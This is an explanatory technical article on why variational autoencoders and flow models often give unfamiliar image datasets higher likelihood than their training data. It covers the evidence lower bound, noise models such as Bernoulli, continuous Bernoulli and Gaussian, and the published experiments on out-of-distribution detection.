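# Why variational autoencoders give unfamiliar images high likelihood, and how the noise model changes the result

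## How does a variational autoencoder score an image?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data, most often images, from a set of examples. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A trained VAE can generate new images and assign any image a likelihood, a number that measures how well the image fits the learned distribution. Likelihood has been proposed for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, on the assumption that an image with low likelihood is probably unfamiliar. In practice, VAEs often give higher likelihood to images from a foreign dataset than to images like those in the training set. How often this happens depends on the datasets and on the noise model, the distribution that the network places over pixel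 values.

### Encoder, latent code and decoder

An ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, explains that this is not enough for a probability model because training doesn't control where the encoder places the codes, so a code picked at random may decode to nonsense. For example, a powerful enough autoencoder could place every training image at its own point on a line and reconstruct each one perfectly, while codes between those points decode to nothing meaningful.

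A VAE replaces both steps with probability distributions. The decoder half defines the model. It starts from a prior $p(z)$ over latent codes $z$, usually a standard normal distribution in each coordinate. Given a code, the decoder outputs the parameters of a distribution $p(x|z)$ over images $x$. The likelihood of an image is the average of $p(x|z)$ over all codes, weighted by the prior:

$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

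An image therefore has a high likelihood when codes that together hold a fair share of the prior probability decode to something close to it. The codes are much shorter than the images. For example, *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga, 2019) uses codes of 10 numbers for grey images of 784 pixels, and 100 numbers for colour images of 3,072 pixel values.

The integral has no exact solution because it contains a neural network, and estimating it by sampling codes from the prior is inefficient because almost none of them decode to anything like the image. The encoder instead outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes for each image, typically a normal distribution with a separate mean and standard deviation for each coordinate. Training pushes this distribution towards the codes that could plausibly have produced the image. The same encoder works for all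 images, so there is no need to run a separate search for each one.

### The evidence lower bound

The encoder gives a computable stand-in for $\log p(x)$. The derivation below follows Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019). Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $z$, averaging it over codes from the encoder changes nothing. The rule $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x)$ then allows a split into two parts:

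$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log \frac{q(z|x)}{p(z|x)}\right]$$

The last part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is never negative. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with the true posterior $p(z|x)$, the distribution over codes that the decoder and prior together imply for this image. Dropping it leaves a quantity that can only be too low. That quantity is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x|z)\,p(z)$ puts it in the form that most papers use:

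$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term. It is high when codes drawn from the encoder decode to distributions under which the original image is probable. The subtracted part is the KL term, which compares the encoder's distribution with the prior. (It is a different divergence from the one dropped above, which involved the posterior.) For a normal encoder with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, and a standard normal prior, it has a closed form:

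$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A coordinate adds nothing to the KL term if it matches the prior exactly, and about 2.3 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) if it has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. In the models of Csiszárik and colleagues, the KL term sums over 10 or 100 coordinates, whereas the reconstruction term sums over hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

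Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximise the average ELBO over the training images. Scoring a new image uses the same quantity with the networks frozen. The encoder outputs means and standard deviations, the program samples a code from the distribution they define, and the decoder maps that code to a distribution for every pixel. The program then adds up the log-probabilities of the actual pixel values and subtracts the KL term. Averaging over several samples makes the result less noisy.

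To see how the bound behaves, suppose a toy model has only two latent codes, A and B, each with prior probability 1/2, and the decoder gives some image a probability of 0.08 under A and 0.02 under B. Then $p(x)$ is 0.05 and $\log p(x)$ is −2.996. An encoder that gives A and B equal weight has a reconstruction term of −3.219 and a KL term of zero, so its ELBO is −3.219, which is 0.223 below $\log p(x)$. The true posterior puts weight 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. An encoder with these weights has a reconstruction term of −2.803 and a KL term of 0.193, so its ELBO equals $\log p(x)$.

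The size of the gap thus depends on how well the encoder fits the image at hand. It need not be the same for every image, and training shrinks it only for images like those in the training set. Importance sampling offers a way to reduce it without changing the model. It draws $K$ codes from the encoder and gives each a weight, then takes the logarithm of the average weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x|z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k|x)}\right]$$

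With $K = 1$ this is the ELBO. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, explains that the result always lies between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$, and that the bound tightens as $K$ grows. In the toy model, two draws from the equal-weight encoder raise the expected score from −3.219 to −3.107. In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, Burda and colleagues (2015) also trained with this tighter bound and obtained better generative models than VAEs with the same architecture. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* warns that importance-weighted estimates scale badly to latent codes with many coordinates.

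Papers on OOD detection use "likelihood" for different quantities. Csiszárik and colleagues use the ELBO. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, estimate $\log p(x)$ with the importance-weighted bound. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, report the log-probability of the input given its reconstruction, averaged over pixels, with no KL term. Their score allows comparison with ordinary autoencoders, which have no prior, but it is not a bound on $\log p(x)$. In the toy model, the better encoder's reconstruction term, −2.803, is higher than the true log-likelihood. An AUROC (a measure of detection accuracy, explained below) based on the reconstruction term can therefore differ from one based on the ELBO for the same network.

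### What a noise model is

The decoder network maps a latent code to an array of numbers the size of an image. If the model treated this array as the exact image, every other image would have probability zero given that code, even one that differed by a single shade in one pixel. The noise model avoids this by spreading probability over pixel values around the decoder's output. It is the distribution $p(x|z)$ in the equations above, and papers also call it the observation model, the decoder likelihood or the visible distribution. In the usual setup, the pixels are independent once the code is fixed, so the reconstruction term is a sum of separate pixel scores. The model can then represent relations between pixels, such as the two sleeves of a shirt having the same shade, only through the latent code.

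The user chooses this distribution before training, and four choices matter here. Bernoulli noise treats each pixel as either black or white, and the decoder outputs the probability of white. Gaussian noise puts a bell curve over brightness, centred on the decoder's output, with a width that the user fixes or the model learns. Quantized Gaussian noise divides a bell curve like this into intervals, one for each brightness level that a stored pixel can take, and gives each level the probability in its interval. Categorical noise gives each of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary 8-bit image its own probability, without assuming that neighbouring levels are similar.

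According to Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise models are the most widely studied. Neither quite fits image data. Bernoulli noise covers only the values 0 and 1, but researchers routinely apply its formula to the grey values in between, which Yong and colleagues call incoherent as probability theory. Gaussian noise assigns probability to brightness values below the minimum and above the maximum. Csiszárik and colleagues concede that Bernoulli noise may be a poor choice for grey or colour images, but they keep it because earlier work used it.

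### Density and probability

The choice of noise model also determines whether the likelihood is a probability or a density. For discrete values, $p(x)$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. For continuous values, as with Gaussian noise, $p(x)$ is a density, or probability per unit of volume. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that a density at one point cannot be interpreted as a probability, though its integral over a region can.

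A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak, so a log-likelihood can be positive. Mattei and Frellsen proved that if a Gaussian decoder's variance is unrestricted, the likelihood of its training data can grow to infinity as the bell curve shrinks around a single training image, and that the resulting models are useless. Setting a minimum width for the curve prevents this. The problem cannot arise with Bernoulli noise on black-and-white data.

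Densities also depend on the unit of measurement. Storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides an image's density by 255 once for each pixel value. For images of the same size, this shifts every log-likelihood by the same amount and preserves their ranking, but raw numbers from studies that use different scales can't be compared directly. Adding a little random noise to the pixel values during training, as Nalisnick and colleagues do in all their experiments, is a partial remedy. The model then learns something closer to the probability of a small region around each image.

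### Why low likelihood should reveal unfamiliar images

The idea of using a density model to detect unfamiliar inputs is older than VAEs. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors in industrial uses of neural networks. He described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and demonstrated it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying more than one fluid at a time.

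Nalisnick and colleagues describe the modern version. A classifier can be confidently wrong on inputs unlike anything in its training set, such as a rotated handwritten digit. So one trains a second model on the same inputs to estimate their density, and the system declines to predict wherever the density is too low, on the reasoning that the classifier has seen too few examples there to be reliable. A panel at a 2017 meeting on approximate Bayesian inference still proposed the idea.

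To set a threshold, the user scores held-out images from the training distribution and finds the value that, for example, 5% of them fall below. The system then flags every new image that scores below this value. It will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images it catches depends on where their scores lie, which the user generally does not know in advance.

Xiao and colleagues summarise a mathematical argument for expecting those scores to be low. Maximising the average log-likelihood of the training data is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the true data distribution to the model. A well-trained model should then approximate the true distribution, under which foreign images have low density. The argument is weak where it moves from the average to an individual foreign image, because the average runs only over data from the training distribution.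 Total probability must add up to one, so raising the density on training images lowers it somewhere else, but the training objective does not directly determine where.

Yong and colleagues trace a second, more intuitive argument through the literature on anomaly detection. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct shoes and shirts should reconstruct a digit badly, and the reconstruction error should show that the digit is unfamiliar. This argument concerns only the reconstruction term, whereas the density argument concerns all of $\log p(x)$.

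### Bits per dimension and AUROC

Raw log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so papers often convert them to bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log p(x)}{d\,\log 2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values. A lower score means a more likely image. For 8-bit images, a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of every pixel would score 8. Xiao and colleagues, who use categorical noise, report an average of 3.20 for a VAE trained and tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With 784 pixels, this corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −1,739 nats. On the same dataset, the VAE of Csiszárik and colleagues with Bernoulli noise averages 0.44. The lower figure does not make it a better model, because they compute it directly from the ELBO on pixel values between 0 and 1, and they caution against comparing it with bits per dimension for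 discrete pixel levels.

Researchers mostly measure detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers wrongly flagged at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen inlier scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

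Suppose three inliers have log-likelihoods of −100, −120 and −150, and three outliers have −110, −140 and −160. The inlier at −100 scores higher than all three outliers, the one at −120 higher than two, and the one at −150 higher than one. The inlier therefore scores higher in six of the nine inlier–outlier pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. If the outliers had scored −90, −110 and −130 instead, the inlier would have scored higher in only three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.33. A value below 0.5 indicates a likelihood inversion, in which outliers tend to have higher likelihoods than inliers. Flagging high scores instead of low ones would raise the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.67, but only a user who already knew what the outliers looked like would have reason to do so.

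AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are, so changing their unit does not affect it. Dividing by the number of pixels does not affect it either when all images have the same size.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments draw on five public image collections.

| Dataset | What it shows | Format | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | Thin bright strokes on a black background; most pixels are exactly zero |
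| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags | 28×28, grey | Black background, but the item fills much of the frame with many grey tones |
| EMNIST-Letters | Handwritten letters | 28×28, grey | Bright strokes on black, very close to MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | Small photographs with varied colours, textures and backgrounds |
| SVHN | House numbers from street photographs | 32×32, colour | Digits on fairly plain surfaces; smooth, often blurry, with few colours in one image |

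MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each contain 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 and 26,032. A typical VAE accepts only one image size, so experimenters pair grey datasets with grey ones and colour with colour. They train the VAE on the training images of one dataset, called the inlier dataset, then score test images from both that dataset and another, called the outlier dataset. The model has not seen any of these test images before. A person can easily tell the two datasets apart in most pairs. The exception is MNIST and EMNIST-Letters, where a handwritten letter O and a zero can be the same shape.

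## What was observed, and in which models?

Nalisnick and colleagues published the first detailed study of likelihood inversion in 2018. They trained several kinds of generative model on one image dataset and scored test images from another. For several pairs of datasets, images from the second received higher likelihoods than images from the first, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Most of their measurements come from a model called Glow, and their evidence for VAEs is much more limited.

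### The experiments with Glow

Glow is a flow-based model, which means that it learns a single invertible function $f$ in place of a separate encoder and decoder. The function turns an image into a code with as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and its inverse recovers the image exactly. The likelihood follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

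The first term is the log-density of the code under a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around the image. A flow can compute both terms exactly, so it needs neither a noise model nor a lower bound. This is one reason Nalisnick and colleagues concentrated on flows.

Their Glow model had 24 steps instead of the original's 96, so that it would fit on one graphics processor. It was still a good density model, with 3.46 bits per dimension (lower means more likely) on CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.35 for the full-sized version. The table gives the main results in the same unit. Its last column comes from separate Glow models trained on the outlier dataset.

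| Training set | Own test images | Outlier test images | Outlier images under a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 | 2.057 |

The gap of 1.075 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is per pixel value, so it amounts to about 2,290 nats of log-likelihood for a colour image with 3,072 values. The last column shows that models trained on other datasets still model digits worse than models trained on digits do, so the CIFAR-10 model has not specialised in house numbers.

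In the histograms, the whole SVHN distribution lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 distribution, so a few extreme images cannot account for the averages. A Glow model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, also gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN than to ImageNet. The inversion did not appear when the researchers trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

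Unfamiliar datasets don't always get higher likelihood than a model's own test data. An early version of the paper includes a Glow model trained on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. It averaged 1.790 bits per dimension on NotMNIST test images and 2.222 on MNIST, so the NotMNIST images got higher likelihood on average, as expected, although the two histograms overlapped considerably. MNIST digits do get higher likelihood than clothes under a model trained on clothes, so their advantage depends on the training data.

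### Constant images, ensembles and the course of training

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on artificial images. A uniform grey image, with the value 128 at every pixel, scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far better than any of the real datasets. Random pixel values scored 15.773, worse than the 8 bits of a uniform guess. The model therefore does give some unfamiliar inputs low likelihood, but it fails on images simpler than its training data, with the uniform grey image as the extreme case.

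To look for the cause, they then split the flow's likelihood into its two terms. The code term put SVHN slightly below CIFAR-10, as expected, but the volume term put SVHN well above and outweighed the code term. This suggested that the model gave images higher likelihood when it stretched space around them. To test this, they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still received the higher likelihood, so a varying volume term can't be necessary for the inversion. They attributed the result to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values, an argument discussed in a later section.

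The model ranked the datasets incorrectly throughout training. The curves of the two scores never crossed, so overtraining did not cause the error and stopping early would not have helped.

Nor did an ensemble. Earlier work had found that averaging several independently trained classifiers reduces their overconfidence on strange inputs. The researchers trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods:

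$$p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} p(x;\theta_m)$$

The histograms barely changed. Taking this average was unlikely to fix the problem, because its logarithm can never fall more than $\log 5$, or about 1.6 nats, below the highest of the five log-likelihoods. An SVHN image would lose a lead of thousands of nats only if all five models gave it a low likelihood, and evidently all five gave SVHN similarly high likelihoods.

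In *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), Choi, Jang and Alemi independently reported the same CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow. Their ensemble score penalises disagreement between the models instead of only averaging their outputs. Other groups found similar problems at about the same time. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two that found PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, unreliable for detecting outliers. They also cite a comparison by Škvára and colleagues, in which VAEs beat a simple nearest-neighbour method only when the experimenters could use known outliers to tune the settings.

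### What the first paper showed for VAEs

For VAEs, Nalisnick and colleagues published histograms of log-likelihoods for two pairs of datasets, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In both, the outliers tended to have higher likelihoods than the inliers. The paper gives no AUROC for these models and does not split their scores into a reconstruction term and a KL term. Its results for constant images, the ensemble and the training curve are all for Glow.

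The histograms show that the inversion can occur in a VAE, but not which part of the model produces it. The analysis of Glow doesn't transfer directly, because a flow has no reconstruction term. A VAE score is also usually a lower bound on the likelihood, so the inversion could arise because the bound is looser for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Glow's exact likelihoods show that an inversion can occur without a loose bound, but they don't rule out that explanation for the VAE.

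### Which noise model did the first VAEs use?

Accounts differ on which noise model Nalisnick's group used in its VAEs. The caption to the group's VAE histograms describes the models as the "convolutional categorical variant" of those in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018), but Csiszárik and colleagues write that the group used Bernoulli noise. The disagreement matters because Csiszárik and colleagues present their own Bernoulli VAE as the original setting, then report what changes when they replace Bernoulli noise with Gaussian noise.

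The confusion may come from the appendix of the earlier study, where Rosca and colleagues state that all their VAEs use Bernoulli noise and a Gaussian encoder unless they specify otherwise. Csiszárik and colleagues took their encoder for grey images from a table in this appendix, so they may well have assumed that the default noise model was Nalisnick's too. But the earlier study's main text also mentions VAEs with categorical noise, in a comparison of noise models on CIFAR-10, so the variant named in the caption did exist.

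For Fashion-MNIST, Nalisnick and colleagues almost certainly used categorical noise. They list a decoder that ends in 256 feature maps, which gives 256 numbers for every pixel. Categorical noise requires exactly this many, one for each brightness level, while Bernoulli noise on a grey image requires only one.

The evidence for categorical noise is weaker for CIFAR-10. The group reused the earlier configuration unchanged for this dataset, and its default was Bernoulli noise. The direct evidence for categorical noise is their own caption and a label in the early version of the paper, which describes one CIFAR-10 VAE as having a "conv-categorical likelihood". The early version also has a histogram for a second CIFAR-10 VAE, with a flow built into its encoder, but its label doesn't specify the noise model. Rosca and colleagues used Bernoulli noise when they compared encoders of this type, so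 this second model may have been a Bernoulli VAE.

Both histograms in the final paper most probably come from categorical VAEs, and Xiao and colleagues read it this way when they copied the setup. If so, the Bernoulli VAE of Csiszárik and colleagues is a new experiment rather than a repetition of the first one. Their comparison of Bernoulli with Gaussian noise remains valid, but it does not show how changing the noise would have affected the original models, because they did not test categorical noise.

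Bernoulli VAEs had already shown a related fault. Rosca and colleagues drew latent codes from the prior and kept those that the encoder would hardly ever produce for real data. Decoding them gave visibly abnormal images, with strong white backgrounds in the models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Both models, which were Bernoulli VAEs by the paper's stated default, assigned these images higher likelihoods than real photographs. This is less surprising than a VAE assigning higher likelihoods to a different dataset, since a model's own output might be expected to score well, but it is an early case of a VAE assigning higher likelihoods to images that look nothing like its training data.

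### Replication in VAEs

In 2020 Xiao and colleagues repeated both experiments with categorical VAEs and reported the numbers missing from the first paper. They trained Glow and PixelCNN on the same data for comparison. The table gives their average bits per dimension.

| Training set | Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
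| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

All three models assigned higher likelihood to MNIST than to Fashion-MNIST, and to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. For the VAEs, likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.165 on the first pair and 0.161 on the second. This means an inlier (Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10) received a higher likelihood than an outlier (MNIST or SVHN) only about one time in six, which is far worse than chance.

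The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 0.49 bits in the VAE, compared with 1.40 in Glow. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a VAE's short latent code loses some of the information in an image, bringing all its scores closer together. The AUROC is still very low because it depends on how the scores rank, not on the size of the gap.

The likelihood of constant images varies more between models than the Glow experiments suggested. When trained on CIFAR-10, Glow, the VAE and PixelCNN all give constant images the highest likelihood. When trained on Fashion-MNIST, only Glow does, while the VAE and PixelCNN give them lower likelihood than real clothes. The Fashion-MNIST VAE still gives MNIST digits higher likelihood than clothes, even though the digits are mostly flat black.

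This replication also weakens the suspicion that loose bounds cause the inversion, because Xiao and colleagues still found it when they used the tighter importance-weighted bound. Their VAE trained on clothes reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 did the same for house numbers. This contradicts the argument that unfamiliar images should have a high reconstruction error.

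### Newer models

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether better generative models rank images correctly. They trained flow-based models of various sizes on CelebA and used the likelihoods to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fitted faces worst were poor detectors, but detection did not improve steadily as the fit improved, and the AUROC eventually fell.

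Li and colleagues also examined a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, and can then generate a new image from pure noise. They scored each test image by its diffusion loss, which measures how well the model removes added noise. This loss approximates a variational lower bound on the log-likelihood, so it is closely related to the ELBO. The score separated ImageNet from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, reasonably well. They wrote that it failed "catastrophically" on Describable Textures, a collection of images of surfaces and patterns.

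As with VAEs, the result depends heavily on which outliers the experimenter picks. The Diffusion Transformer works on compressed codes instead of raw pixels, so its diffusion loss contains no Bernoulli, Gaussian or categorical distribution over pixel values. The choice of pixel noise can change how a VAE ranks two datasets, but it therefore can't be the only reason likelihood-based detection fails.

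Li and colleagues added noise to texture images at three strengths and used the model to restore them. The reconstructions were often accurate, although the model had never been trained on that dataset. They resemble those from the much smaller VAEs.

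## How does each noise model turn pixel values into a score?

Each pixel's score in the reconstruction term depends on the pixel's actual value $x$ and on the decoder's output for that pixel, $\hat{x}$. The score is highest when the decoder reproduces the pixel exactly, and it falls as the error grows:

$$\text{pixel score} = \text{perfect-reconstruction score}(x) - \text{cost of error}(x, \hat{x})$$

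The noise model determines both parts of the score. The perfect-reconstruction score depends on the pixel's value and the noise model's formula, not on how well the network has learned to reproduce images. If this score is higher for black pixels than for grey ones, an image with a lot of black has an advantage over a greyer image, regardless of the training data. Brightness usually runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, with mid-grey at 0.5.

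### Bernoulli noise

A Bernoulli distribution describes one flip of a possibly biased coin. With $\hat{x}$ as the probability of white, the pixel score is

$$\log p(x|z) = x \log \hat{x} + (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x})$$

Under the Bernoulli noise model, a white pixel's score is the log of the decoder's output, so an output of 0.9 scores log 0.9, or −0.105 nats. A black pixel's score is the log of one minus the output.

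The formula also produces a number when $x$ is a grey value, which is why people can train Bernoulli VAEs on ordinary images. As the OVGU AI Lab, a university research group, explains in teaching notes on reconstruction losses, the score for a grey pixel also peaks at $\hat{x} = x$, so it works as a training objective. But the height of the peak depends on the pixel. Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2022), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, obtain the perfect-reconstruction score by setting $\hat{x} = x$:

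$$x \log x + (1-x)\log(1-x)$$

Under the Bernoulli noise model, a perfectly reconstructed pixel scores 0 if it is black or white and −0.693 (log 0.5) if it is mid-grey. A black pixel that the decoder renders as mid-grey also scores −0.693.

The differences add up over an image. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, half of them mid-grey and the rest black or white. Even if the decoder reproduces it perfectly, it scores 392 × 0.693, or about 272 nats, less than a perfectly reproduced image in pure black and white. That difference is as large as a typical total score on Fashion-MNIST, where the Bernoulli VAE of Csiszárik and colleagues averages 0.44 bits per dimension, which is a total score of about −239 nats per image.

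Bernoulli noise also charges different amounts for the same error. Near a perfect reconstruction, the cost is approximately

$$\frac{(\hat{x}-x)^2}{2x(1-x)}$$

so it is lowest for mid-grey. An error of 0.1 costs 0.020 nats on a mid-grey pixel, compared with 0.105 on a black one. This partly offsets the advantage of black pixels, but only when the decoder makes errors, and the amounts are small next to the 0.693 that separates the two perfect scores.

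### Why the Bernoulli formula is not a likelihood for grey images

A probability density over brightness must have a total area of 1 between black and white. The Bernoulli formula, applied to grey values, has an area of 0.5 when the decoder outputs 0.5, and less for any other output. At an output of 0.01, the area is 0.21. The shortfall varies with the decoder's output, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison of two images.

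Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, found the Bernoulli formula applied to non-binary pixel values throughout the literature, including in Kingma and Welling's original VAE paper and in tutorials for the software libraries PyTorch and Keras. They examined several ways to justify this. The simplest is to round every pixel to black or white, which makes the Bernoulli distribution valid but severely degrades photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. One could also treat the formula as an ordinary measure of error instead of a probability. This works for training, but the score is then not a density, so an argument that unfamiliar images should have low density no longer applies to it.

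A third justification, which Kingma and Welling suggested, is to treat each grey value as the probability that the pixel is white. A pixel with brightness 0.3 would be white 30% of the time, and the training set would consist of endless random black-and-white versions of each image. For a fixed latent code, the average score of these versions equals the Bernoulli formula. But as Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham point out, a VAE trained on such versions would encode each one separately and get a different distribution over codes each time, so the two objectives differ.

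The coin-flip interpretation helps explain the bias. A perfectly reconstructed pixel's score is the negative of the coin's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the flip is. A mid-grey pixel corresponds to a fair coin, and no decoder can predict a fair coin's flips correctly more than half the time.

### Continuous Bernoulli noise

Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham's own solution was to keep the formula and divide by its area. The result, the continuous Bernoulli distribution, is a proper density over all brightness values from 0 to 1:

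$$p(x|\lambda) = C(\lambda)\,\lambda^x(1-\lambda)^{1-x}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2\lambda)}{1-2\lambda}$$

The decoder outputs $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. The normalising constant $C(\lambda)$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0.5$, where it equals 2, and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0 or 1. Omitting the constant therefore matters most for black or white pixels, which undermines the common defence that nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white anyway.

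Unlike in the ordinary Bernoulli distribution, $\lambda$ is not the average brightness. The average is

$$\mu(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{2\lambda - 1} + \frac{1}{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2\lambda)}$$

and it is always closer to mid-grey than $\lambda$ is. A perfect reconstruction therefore requires the $\lambda$ whose average equals the pixel's value, which is also the $\lambda$ that gives the pixel its highest density. There is no simple formula for it, so Chauhan and colleagues search for it numerically. The table shows the resulting scores in nats next to those for ordinary Bernoulli noise. Both columns are symmetric, so a pixel at 0.9 scores the same as one at 0.1.

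| Pixel value | Bernoulli | Continuous Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | no upper limit |
| 0.01 | −0.06 | 3.61 |
| 0.1 | −0.33 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | −0.56 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | −0.69 | 0 |

The correction therefore strengthens the preference for black and white, because the distribution, with only one adjustable number, can slope steeply towards either but can't form a narrow peak in the middle. The highest density it can give a mid-grey pixel is 1, which happens when the distribution is flat and every brightness has the same density.

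In practice, the score for black has a limit because the software keeps $\lambda$ away from 0 and 1. The OVGU AI Lab reports that the original code stops at 0.9999, so a black or white pixel can score at most 2.22 nats. The best possible score for the image with 392 mid-grey pixels would then be about 870 nats below that of a black-and-white image, compared with 272 under ordinary Bernoulli noise.

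Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham proposed the continuous Bernoulli distribution to train better VAEs, not to detect outliers. On MNIST, their VAE had an ELBO about 300 nats higher than a VAE trained with the ordinary formula, when they scored both with the proper density. It stayed ahead across a range of alterations that made the images closer to pure black and white or closer to uniform grey.

They also reported sharper images, but the OVGU AI Lab disputes this, noting that the published pictures show $\lambda$ instead of the average brightness. When the lab trained its own model and plotted the averages, the extra sharpness disappeared and backgrounds that should have been pure black or white came out grey. The grey comes from the limit on $\lambda$, since a $\lambda$ of 0.9999 gives an average brightness of only 0.89. In the lab's tests on MNIST, the two noise models produced digits of similar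 quality after it tuned the weight of the KL term for each.

### Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the pixel score is

$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{(x-\hat{x})^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma - \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

When a pixel is reconstructed perfectly, the squared-error term of the Gaussian log-likelihood is zero, and the rest is −0.92 nats at $\sigma = 1$ or 1.38 at $\sigma = 0.1$, whatever the pixel's value. Yong and colleagues identify this as the crucial difference from both Bernoulli models. If $\sigma$ is fixed, all images of the same size have the same best possible score, so only reconstruction errors and the KL term can make their scores differ.

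When the bell curve is centred on black, half of it lies below zero, outside the possible range. A truncated Gaussian avoids this by cutting the curve off at black and white and rescaling the rest to an area of 1. Rescaling doubles the density at the centre of a curve centred on black, which adds 0.693 nats, but hardly changes a narrow curve centred on mid-grey. The correction therefore reintroduces a preference for black and white. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham tried a truncated Gaussian and found that it performed far worse than all the alternatives.

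The width of the curve determines how much errors count. Suppose the average squared error is 0.01 per pixel, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the brightness range. Over 784 pixels, this costs

$$\frac{784 \times 0.01}{2\sigma^2}$$

or 3.9 nats at $\sigma = 1$ and 392 nats at $\sigma = 0.1$. The KL term has no such factor. A latent coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 costs about 2.3 nats in both cases. At $\sigma = 1$, two of these coordinates would cost more than the entire reconstruction error, so training gains little from storing fine detail in the code. At $\sigma = 0.1$, storing detail is well worth the cost.

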